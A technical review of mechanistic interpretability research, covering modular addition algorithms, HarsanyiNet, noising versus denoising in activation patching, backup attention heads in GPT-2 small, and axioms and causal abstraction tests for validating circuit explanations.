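In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms both follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. That theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, of the numbers from 0 to 11, only 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and of those four, only 11 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

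A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, but each hidden unit still responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Units with different frequencies respond to different sets, and their combined output is highest for the right answer.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of p = 59, their formula gives a 90% probability that five random frequencies are enough to put the right answer's logit at least 0.5 above every other. When they replaced hidden units with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, accuracy stayed at 100% under a wide range of training settings.

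They compare the shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of connections, which a programmer can implement with a linked list or a queue. They accept that the clock and pizza circuits can be very different. On this view, Zhong and colleagues found two implementations of one algorithm, so whether two networks use "the same method" depends on how detailed the description is.

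Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur in practice. They examined two of Zhong and colleagues' published networks, one classified as a clock and one as a pizza. In both, the hidden units for a single frequency formed the pizza's disc just before the ReLU, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. They found a similar pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks.

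This is strong evidence that the early stages are alike, but part of the disagreement arises because the groups examined different parts of the network. Nanda and colleagues found products of sines and cosines in the hidden units after the ReLU step, which can create such products from a plain sum. Some differences between networks also remain. Zhong and colleagues compared how sensitive a logit is to each number's representation, and the two sensitivities are equal in a pizza but generally not in a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that this measure doesn't always separate networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention, but the two groups still differ strongly on it in their own statistics. The question isn't settled, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still treats the clock as the known mechanism of the standard network.

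Networks of other kinds differ more clearly. Llama, for example, uses a base-10 method. Even small networks differ from one another: those with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers use every available frequency (29 for p = 59), while the others use only a handful. Whichever side is right about the clock and the pizza, the pair's score of 58/59 describes neither the circles nor the approximate cosets.

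### A network built to match its scores

Interaction scores can describe a network's mechanism if the designer builds the network to compute them. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), from Zhang's group, presents an architecture whose hidden units compute Harsanyi interactions. The design is meant to give exact Shapley values in a single run of the network.

Each hidden unit in the first layer receives a chosen set of input features, and each later unit receives the outputs of a chosen set of earlier units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, sets the result to 0 if any input is 0, and applies a ReLU. A unit's receptive field is the set of all input features that feed into it, directly or through other units. Masking any of those features makes the unit output 0, while changing other features has no effect on it. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the hidden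 units' outputs.

On the masked versions of one input, each unit is therefore a scaled AND of the features in its receptive field. Its only non-zero dividend is the one for that full set, and the dividend equals the unit's activation. By linearity, the dividend of a group S for the whole network is

I(S) = Σ over units u with receptive field S of w_u·z_u,

where z_u is the unit's activation on the unmasked input and w_u is its weight in the output. The Shapley values follow from these dividends in the usual way.

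Chen, Lou and colleagues checked the Shapley values against brute-force calculations with up to 12 features and found errors of about one ten-millionth. The design still classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly in the MNIST dataset and 89.3% of small photographs in CIFAR-10. An earlier design that had exact Shapley values but allowed interactions among only a few features reached 40.2% and 20.5%.

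In a HarsanyiNet, a non-zero dividend for "eye, nose and mouth" means that at least one hidden unit responds only when all three are present. In an ordinary network, a non-zero dividend doesn't support this conclusion about the mechanism. Even in a HarsanyiNet, the conclusion holds only for the baseline built into the design, because masking with another value may not switch the units off.

Even here, the scores leave out part of the mechanism. As with networks A and B earlier, two HarsanyiNets can have the same dividends although only one of them combines features 1 and 2 before adding feature 3. A dividend is also the sum of the contributions from all units with the same receptive field, so large positive and negative contributions can cancel. In the network for photographs, the 512 units at each location share a receptive field, so they get a single combined score.

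The scores correspond to units because of the architecture, not the axioms, so an ordinary network with the same dividends may contain none of these AND units.

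## Interactions between a network's internal parts

The formulas for interaction scores also work when the players are parts inside a network rather than input features. N is then a set of these parts, such as neurons, learned features (directions in the space of activations) or attention heads (the separate units that carry out a transformer's attention). For any subset S of N, v(S) is the network's output on one fixed input when the parts in S work normally and the researcher ablates the rest, by removing them or overwriting their values. Every theorem that takes v as given still applies.

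Scores for parts can distinguish networks that scores for features cannot. Networks A and C from earlier agree on every input, but only C has an inner unit for "1 and 2". With all three features visible, setting that unit to 0 lowers C's output from 1 to 0. The earlier proposition also applies to parts, so two networks that respond identically to every ablation of the chosen parts get identical scores, even if those parts work differently internally.

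The researcher also has to choose the parts and decide what an ablated part should output. It could be zero, the part's average value or its value on another prompt. This output serves as the baseline, and the scores depend on it.

Interactions between a network's parts don't have to match interactions between its input features. Suppose two hidden units both copy feature 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is on. The only non-zero dividend over features belongs to feature 1 alone, but the units interact because either one is enough to turn the output on. Now suppose one unit computes the AND of features 1 and 2, another copies feature 3, and the output is their sum. Features 1 and 2 interact, but the units don't. So an interaction between attention heads isn't enough to show that input words interact, or vice versa.

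### The interaction inside a single-part effect

The usual way to measure one part is activation patching, which compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. The standard example uses the language model GPT-2 small and the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification, to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The output is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. A common corrupted prompt uses three different names, so none repeats.

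Patching can go in two directions. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces one head's values with those from the corrupted prompt, and records how far the output falls. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, restores the head's clean values, and records how far the output rises.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that these two effects differ by an interaction. Their result is easy to restate in terms of a value function. Let one player be the head M, and let the other, B, be everything that bypasses it. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so information always has a route around the head. Let "visible" mean clean and "hidden" mean corrupted. Then

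denoising effect of M = v({M}) − v(∅),

noising effect of M = v({M,B}) − v({B}), and

noising − denoising = v({M,B}) − v({M}) − v({B}) + v(∅).

The last line is the Harsanyi dividend of the pair. Noising is the more common method, so many published effects attributed to one head include this dividend. The next table gives averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
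|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | copies the right name to the output | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | pushes against the right name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks as the most important head under denoising but only twelfth under noising, where L9H6 appears harmful. L5H5, in contrast, looks more important under noising than under denoising. Restoring it alone has almost no effect, because the heads that use its information are still running on a prompt without a repeated name. Each column measures a head's effect in a different context, so neither gives the head's true importance.

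For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the denoising effect varies between prompts by more than its average size. Interaction scores for features usually explain a single input, so averages over prompts can't confirm or refute an explanation of a particular sentence.

A second result explains when the interaction is large. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in the head's output and in the bypass between the two prompts. The interaction equals

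δ_Mᵀ·H·δ_B,

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the rest of the network over the region between the four runs. The interaction vanishes if the rest of the network is linear there, up to a constant, and it tends to be small if the two prompts are alike.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the choice of baseline does for features. When the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads have a correlation of 0.996. For the Mary and John task, the correlation is 0.919 if the corrupted prompt swaps the two names and 0.509 if it uses three new ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three new names is 0.15.

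Vaidvanathan and colleagues also tested 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from written programs. Compiled networks have the advantage that their algorithms are known. But in 99 of these, no interaction exceeded 0.00001, so most of them would be a poor test of interaction scores for parts.

### Removing several parts at once

Let d(C) be the fall in output when the researcher corrupts a whole set C of parts in the clean run. The same paper proves that

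d(C) = Σ over M in C of d({M}) + Σ over T⊆C with |T| ≥ 2 of J(T),

where J(T) = Σ over R⊆T of (−1)^(|T|−|R|) d(R).

This is universal matching applied to removed parts instead of visible features, so it holds for any network. In terms of v, J(T) is the OR score that Li and Zhang defined for input features. If two parts form an AND, removing either one or both lowers the output by 1, so J is −1. If they form an OR, removing one changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 1, so J is +1. The pair's dividend has the opposite sign in each case, so anyone comparing studies has to check whether the scores measure the effect of adding parts or removing them.

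Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a negative J for all 36 pairs in which one head helps detect the repeated name and the other uses this information to suppress the name. Corrupting L5H5 alone causes a drop of 1.082 and corrupting L8H6 alone causes a drop of 1.214, but corrupting both causes a drop of 1.793, less than the sum of 2.296. This would be expected if the heads work in sequence, since corrupting one makes the next less useful.

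In the whole model, corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the output by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowers it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowers it by only 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone. Once the circuit is corrupted, the other heads push the output towards the wrong name, so corrupting them too raises it by 1.08. No single score can describe what these heads contribute, because they raise the output when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is corrupted.

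The second circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Its early layers of ordinary hidden units, called MLPs, were thought to form a chain with one gap, in which MLP2 did not rely on MLP1. Replacing MLP1's output with its average lowers the score by 0.374, and replacing MLP2's lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. A chain would give a negative interaction, meaning a combined drop smaller than the sum, so these two layers seem to compensate partly for the loss of each other.

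The Mary and John task depends on a joint effect of words, since the model uses the repetition of "John" to rule that name out. The chain of heads is a plausible mechanism for that effect. But these experiments don't score groups of words on the same prompts, so they don't show which interaction between words, if any, a given group of heads produces.

### Backup heads

Removing the three attention heads that copy the right name barely harms GPT-2 small, because other heads take over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by setting heads' outputs to zero. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one.

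| Heads removed | Sum of the single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If we treat the primary heads as one player and the backups as another, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint effect. The effects of a random set of heads of the same size were roughly additive. This is a fairly weak control because random heads may do too little on this task to interact. Eleven heads that each affect the task on their own would be a stronger control.

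Gong and colleagues prove that single ablations and gradients can miss a backup in an intact network. Let p be 1 while the primary part works and 0 if it fails, let b = 1 be the backup's activation, and let the output be p + (1 − p)b. While p is 1, removing the backup doesn't change the output, and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − p, which is 0. Both results would be the same for a unit with no connection to the output. But if the primary part fails, removing the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0.

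Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, once with the primary heads and once without them, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. If the effects keep their signs, the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all interactions between it and one or more primary heads. Three primary heads give seven such interactions, and the two comparisons capture only their sum, in which positive and negative interactions can cancel.

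Gong and colleagues' ranking places a random backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time. The best of the standard attribution methods they applied to the intact model reaches 66.5%. Also on the intact model, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the primary heads reaches 93%, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name reaches 96%, although the second measure requires knowing in advance what the backups do. When Gong and colleagues replaced the primary heads with 16 wrong sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, their ranking succeeded only about 40% of the time.

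This is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the primary heads. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five backups from the intact model's attention patterns and direct contributions, and the ranking did even better on it. They also removed the primary heads while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so they couldn't compensate. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held instead. This is direct evidence that the eight heads compensate for the removed ones, even though only four of them are on the original list of backups.

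The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, growth in a head's effect correlated positively with the repair it carried out, but the average correlation across all twelve was only 0.123. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed heads that continue repeated sequences, together with the heads their method picked. Averaged across model families, this did 6.7 times as much damage as removing the repeated-sequence heads together with random ones. When a gradient method that uses only the intact model picked the additional heads, the figure was 6.9.

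Vaidvanathan and colleagues overwrote heads with values from a corrupted prompt and got different results for the individual backups. Three of the four backups that most resemble the primary heads had interactions of at most 0.02 with them. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the primary heads were ablated. The disagreement may come from the kind of ablation or from the measure of the output. Gong and colleagues rank heads using the model's whole distribution over next words, and their ranking is consistent across four kinds of ablation.

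Backup heads create a problem for treating interactions between words as the network's mechanism. Removing the primary heads changes the output on the full prompt by only about a tenth. If the outputs on masked versions of the prompt change as little, the scores for groups of words will stay almost the same even though different heads produce them.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Backups and chains also affect which circuits researchers find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, in which several "sender" parts feed one "receiver". An AND gate needs all its senders, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. The paper's toy network has two senders, whose total input to the receiver is x. Each sender contributes 1, except in the ADDER gate, where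 one contributes 1.5.

| Gate | Receiver's output | Fall when noising one sender | Rise when denoising one sender | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising breaks one sender while the other still works, which changes the output of an AND but not of an OR. Denoising starts with both senders broken and restores one, so it detects the senders in an OR but misses those in an AND. Both methods detect the senders in an ADDER. The difference between a sender's noising and denoising effects is again the pair's dividend.

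Under noising, a greedy search that permanently removes any connection that seems unimportant finds only one of the two inputs to an OR gate. It removes the first input it tests because the second still works, then keeps the second because the first is gone, so the resulting circuit depends on the search order. Using both noising and denoising made the circuits vary less between runs.

The procedure labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task, AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, while OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, which fits the idea that OR gates are backups. Across three tasks, ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which counts against the view that the network's inner workings are mainly AND gates.

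The number of gates of each kind is less certain. One search method found about equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while another found far more ADDERs. The labels are also too coarse for some relationships. Suppose a receiver is on when exactly one of its two senders is on. Noising one sender changes the output from 0 to 1, and so does denoising one, so the procedure calls the gate an ADDER although the pair's dividend is −2. When Chen and colleagues compared removing one connection with removing two, the labels fitted on average, which doesn't rule out exceptions like this.

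Real heads can behave in similarly awkward ways. L10H7 normally pushes the model away from the correct name, but removing L8H6 halves this effect, and removing the primary heads reverses it. Even if two heads interact as a clean AND gate, we can't infer an AND between two words without knowing which words each head responds to.

### Are interactions between parts sparse?

Sparse scores for words would at least fit a network's internal behavior if its parts also interacted in only a few groups. Butler and colleagues applied their tree-based method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three layers at a time, from the beginning, middle and end of the model, and set the heads outside each tested subset to zero. Their value function was the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history.

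They then used the scores to decide which heads to remove. The pruned models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned with single-head scores or with the best of 5,000 random selections. This held for all three groups of layers, so interactions between heads carry useful information that single-head scores leave out. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, also accounted for a larger share of the effects in deeper layers.

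Heads in the same layer of this model work in parallel, so they don't receive one another's outputs. Their interactions must therefore arise later, either in the rest of the network or in the step from logits to accuracy. Each answer counts as right or wrong, so two heads that contribute additively to the right answer's logit can still interact in their effect on accuracy. The experiment shows which heads an engineer can remove together without losing much accuracy, but not that those heads jointly detect anything in the question.

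In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), an older attempt to find sparsity directly, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues suspected that neurons and heads were the wrong parts to study. They rotated each layer's activations into new directions, chosen so that each would affect as few directions in the next layer as possible. They discarded directions that hardly varied or had no influence on the next layer. They measured the remaining connections by applying Integrated Gradients between adjacent layers, and tested sparsity by removing the weakest connections while keeping the network's performance at a set level.

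"Interaction" here means the influence of one direction on another in the next layer, not a joint effect beyond the separate effects. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted their scores to satisfy implementation invariance, which prevents a score for the whole network from reflecting its internal steps. When the axiom is applied one layer at a time, the scores can't reflect what happens between two neighbouring layers, but they can still reflect the order of the steps.

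The method found sparser connections than a standard choice of directions in two small networks, one for modular addition and one for classifying photographs. In GPT-2 small and a tiny model trained on children's stories, the connections remained relatively dense and the directions were no easier to interpret. This result is evidence against the idea that a simple change of directions will reveal a sparse mechanism in a language model. A sparse mechanism could still exist, because the method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and language models may have many more. The result is also compatible with sparse scores for words, since a dense computation can produce a function with few interactions.

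Counting how often joint effects are smaller than the sum of single effects would not settle whether a network's parts form ANDs either, because the interpretation depends on the direction of the intervention. When a researcher restores parts, smaller joint effects would point to ORs, since restoring all the parts of an AND has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each one. When a researcher removes parts, smaller joint effects would point to ANDs. For example, removing any one part of a three-part AND lowers the output by 1, so the single effects sum to 3, but removing all three parts also lowers the output by only 1.

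## Requirements that refer to internal computation

A requirement must refer to the steps between a network's input and its output to ensure mechanistic faithfulness, and axioms about v don't refer to them. It must specify which parts of the network count as steps, how to translate the numbers inside those parts into the terms of the explanation, and how much disagreement is allowed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's layer-by-layer definition doesn't specify what counts as a close match or who supplies the translation.

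### Four axioms for a step-by-step explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat a network as a chain of steps and an explanation as a second, readable program with the same number of steps. On a given input, sᵢ is the network's activations after step i, and aᵢ is the program's state after its step i. αᵢ translates activations into program states, and γᵢ translates program states back into activations. hᵢ is the program's step i, and Fᵢ(s) is the network's final answer when it resumes from activations s after step i. Each axiom requires an equation to hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from a stated distribution.

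| Axiom | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(sᵢ) = aᵢ | After i steps, network and program are in the same state |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(sᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁)) | Starting from the network's own state, the program's step i gives the network's next state |
| Prefix replaceability | Fᵢ(γᵢ(aᵢ)) = the network's answer | The program can take over the first i steps without changing the answer |
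| Component replaceability | Fᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁)))) = the network's answer | The program can take over step i alone without changing the answer |

These axioms can distinguish networks to which every interaction index assigns the same values. Networks A and B from earlier both compute the AND of three features. One program for this function checks whether features 1 and 2 are both visible, then combines the result with feature 3. B passes without error because its inner unit holds the result of the first check. A's only intermediate number is the total z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 2, which is 0 whenever exactly two features are visible. No translation can turn that 0 into "yes" for features 1 and 2 and "no" for features 1 and 3, so A fails prefix equivalence.

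The prefix axioms are needed because small errors accumulate. If each step is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, component equivalence doesn't guarantee that 100 steps together are right on any input. Palumbo and colleagues find no guarantee for replaceability without strong extra assumptions.

They also describe two more demanding axioms, which they leave for future work. Both require that compiling the program back into a network produce the original architecture, and the stronger one also requires exactly the original weights.

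### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a task called 2-SAT. A puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₀ is true or x₃ is false", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. They trained a two-layer transformer on puzzles with ten clauses and up to five variables. It classified 99.76% of new puzzles correctly, and they concluded that it works by brute force:

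1. The first layer parses the puzzle. It gathers the two conditions of each clause at the position of the second one.
2. The second layer tries out assignments, of which there are 32. Only 34 of its 512 hidden units noticeably affect the answer, and each responds mainly to puzzles that particular assignments satisfy.
3. The output works like an OR. All 34 units push towards "satisfiable", and one strong activation is enough.

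The hidden units have two descriptions. In the simple one, a unit switches on if any assignment on its list satisfies the puzzle. The other uses small decision trees, which also let an assignment switch a unit off. For example, unit 29 is on when one particular assignment satisfies the puzzle and two others don't. The error rates in the table are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals.

| Step | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
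|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Try assignments (simple) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Try assignments (trees) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| OR, after the simple description | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| OR, after the trees | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The simple description predicts the network's answers better than the trees do but predicts its hidden units worse, so comparing only outputs would favor the description that matches the hidden units less well. The equivalence errors make both descriptions look worse than they are, because a puzzle counts as an error if even one of the 34 units is wrong. If the units' errors were independent, an equivalence error of 18.2% would mean an error of about 0.6% per unit.

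To show how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues made the program misread 1% of clauses at random. With ten clauses per puzzle, this made the parse wrong for almost 10% of puzzles. With the trees, the prefix error of the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, while the component errors of the later steps stayed the same.

The results depend heavily on the translations. The parse is almost perfect if "x₀ or x₃" counts as the same clause as "x₃ or x₀", but the error is 84.9% if order matters. The researchers count a hidden unit as "on" if its activation is above 0.5, but they set it to 2 when they write "on" back into the network. Without this amplification, replaceability errors rise to 13.5% for the simple description and 24.9% for the trees. The network apparently often needs several moderately active units, so part of the clean OR comes from the translation.

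They also tested the known algorithm of the clock network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The algorithm passed without error when they counted two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on everything downstream. The error was 100% when they instead rounded the values at the middle step to one decimal place. They acknowledge that the first, more lenient rule limits what they can confirm with the equivalence axioms about the network's internal behaviour.

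### Interventions that have to agree

Causal abstraction is an older and more general way to compare a network with an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both as causal models, in which each variable depends on others and a researcher can overwrite any of them. Each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own set of internal units, with a rule for reading the variable's value from their activations. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

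τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same state as translating the intervention and then making it in the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm computes the AND of three features in two steps. It first computes P, which is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both visible, and then outputs 1 if P is 1 and feature 3 is visible. We apply activation patching, a common intervention, to both the network and the algorithm. If only feature 3 is visible and we copy in P from a run where features 1 and 2 are visible, the algorithm outputs 1.

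In B, P corresponds to the inner unit. Copying that unit's value makes B output 1 as well, and B and the algorithm agree for all 64 combinations of two masked inputs. Network C has the same inner unit and a second one, ReLU(1 − z₁ − z₂), whose output it subtracts. If we copy only the "1 and 2" unit into C, the second unit still outputs 1 and cancels it, so C outputs 0. Copying both units gives 1, and all 64 combinations again agree, so in C, P corresponds to the pair of units. A researcher who watched only the "1 and 2" unit would see it track P perfectly and could wrongly conclude that it alone corresponds to P.

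Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023), which sets out the formal theory, notes that a trained network's weights give no insight into whether it implements a particular algorithm. Its example is a psychology task in which one is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The paper reports that earlier work found no correspondence between any set of units and "the first pair matches", but found one after rotating the layer's activations into new directions.

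Allowing such translations raises the question of how much computation they may perform. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two internal variables for the same task, where one records whether the first pair matches and the other already holds the final answer. The circuit never stores whether the second pair matches, but a translation can calculate it from those two variables. With that translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately.

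Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if translations can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, non-linear translations reached 100% agreement on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough. This suggests that the strength of the evidence depends largely on how complex the translation is, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy.

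Geiger and colleagues accept even unrestricted translations as implementation in a minimal sense, because a researcher can still learn from them how to control the network. But they don't consider every such implementation a good explanation, because an explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help with that. This criterion is sensible, although whether a translation counts as a good explanation then depends on which new inputs matter.

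### Many explanations can pass

Even if we allow only simple translations, a network can pass the test for several algorithms. Network A adds up z₁, z₂ and z₃. If we treat the partial sum z₁ + z₂ as a part of the network, A passes for an algorithm that checks features 1 and 2 first. It also passes for one that checks features 1 and 3 first if we treat z₁ + z₃ as a part instead, and the weights give no reason to prefer either algorithm.

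Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three units. They searched first for circuits and then for ways to read each unit as a logic gate, and found 85 circuits that reproduced the outputs perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent readings each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for internal variables that passed every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

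As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

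These networks have only two inputs, so few observations constrain each explanation. Larger tasks might rule out more explanations, but when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structures. Finding many valid circuits doesn't refute this claim, but it shows that common tests can't identify the ideal explanation.

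Méloux and colleagues suggest combining several criteria, or requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also consider giving up uniqueness and asking only for explanations that support prediction and control. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's standards as still evolving and propose a framework for evaluating mechanistic claims.

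### Comparing explanations by what implements them

If one network has many valid explanations, comparing explanations one at a time is unreliable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes comparing whole families of networks instead. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their method can compare two networks without anyone writing down an interpretation of either. It makes variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether each network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one into the other more accurately. With n rounds of two comparisons, let s be the number that favour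 the network's own variant. The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks share an interpretation, both outcomes of each comparison should occur equally often, so s/n is about 1 and the score is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They built six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. On the Mary and John task, they compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Pairs within a family averaged 0.73 for one family and 0.92 for the other, while pairs across families averaged 0.13. This agrees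 with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

For pretrained models, however, the method needs a circuit before it can make variants, and Méloux and colleagues showed that circuits may not be unique. A high score also doesn't identify the shared interpretation.

The principle does help identify the problem with interaction scores. If a list of dividends only describes v, then every network with that value function implements it, including A, B and C. The list can describe mechanism only if it is a program that fewer networks implement.

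### An internal variable for each interaction

The obvious program has one variable b_S for each interaction on the list. The variable is 1 when every feature in S is visible and 0 otherwise, and the program outputs

v(∅) + Σ over listed S of I(S)·b_S.

The following test is an inference from the two frameworks, neither of which deals with interaction scores. A network implements the program if, for each listed interaction, it has an internal variable that meets two conditions:

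- **Reading.** On every masked input, the variable is on exactly when all the features in S are visible.
- **Writing.** Switching the variable off lowers the output by I(S), and switching it on raises the output by I(S), whatever the settings of the other interactions' variables.

For an OR interaction, the variable would be on when any feature in S is visible. The writing condition requires the researcher to hold the other variables fixed. Otherwise even HarsanyiNet, whose units compute interactions by design, could fail the condition, because switching off one unit can also switch off later units that depend on it.

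Universal matching doesn't guarantee either condition, as the "not good" example shows. The pair has a dividend of −1.8, so switching off its variable should raise the output from −1 to 0.8, as it does in the program that adds up separate effects. If a network instead stores the earlier lookup table, with one unit for each row, the unit for "not good" meets the reading condition, but switching it off raises the output only to 0. This test therefore distinguishes the two systems. Masking a word can't, because hiding "not" removes that word's own effect of −0.2 along with the pair's effect.

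The verdict changes, however, if the test accepts combinations of units as variables. Let r_n, r_g and r_b be the units for the rows "not", "good" and "not good". The table's output is

−0.2r_n + r_g − r_b = −0.2(r_n + r_b) + (r_g + r_b) − 1.8r_b.

If the three variables are r_n + r_b, r_g + r_b and r_b, switching off the third while holding the other two fixed raises the output by exactly 1.8, and the lookup table passes the test. This translation is linear, so banning non-linear translations would not exclude it. Researchers would therefore have to fix the permitted translations in advance and repeat the test on a network with random weights. If that network also passes, the translation accounts for the result.

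Passing would confirm the listed interactions but not show that the list is complete. B passes with its one interaction among all three features because its final unit meets both conditions, but its list omits the inner unit for features 1 and 2. A correct interaction could also fail, because backups can hide the effect of switching a variable off. Palumbo and colleagues describe the same difficulty for their own axioms. They sketch a further axiom that involves replacing several parts at once, but say that nobody can yet check it efficiently.

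A single test takes modest effort, but finding the variables is harder. To run a test, a researcher can sample masked inputs and interventions, and about 300 trials without a failure would put the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

*Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is one of two studies of interactions that come close to this test. It calculates AND and OR scores for the ten main directions of variation in a middle layer, instead of for input features, and masks a direction by setting it to a baseline value. The scores were sparser than those for input features, although the share of them needed to match the output to within 10% ranged from 0.3% to 30.9%, depending on the network. The method intervenes inside the network but still calculates the scores from the network's outputs. A large score for two directions therefore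 shows that later layers combine them, but it doesn't identify a variable that holds the combination.

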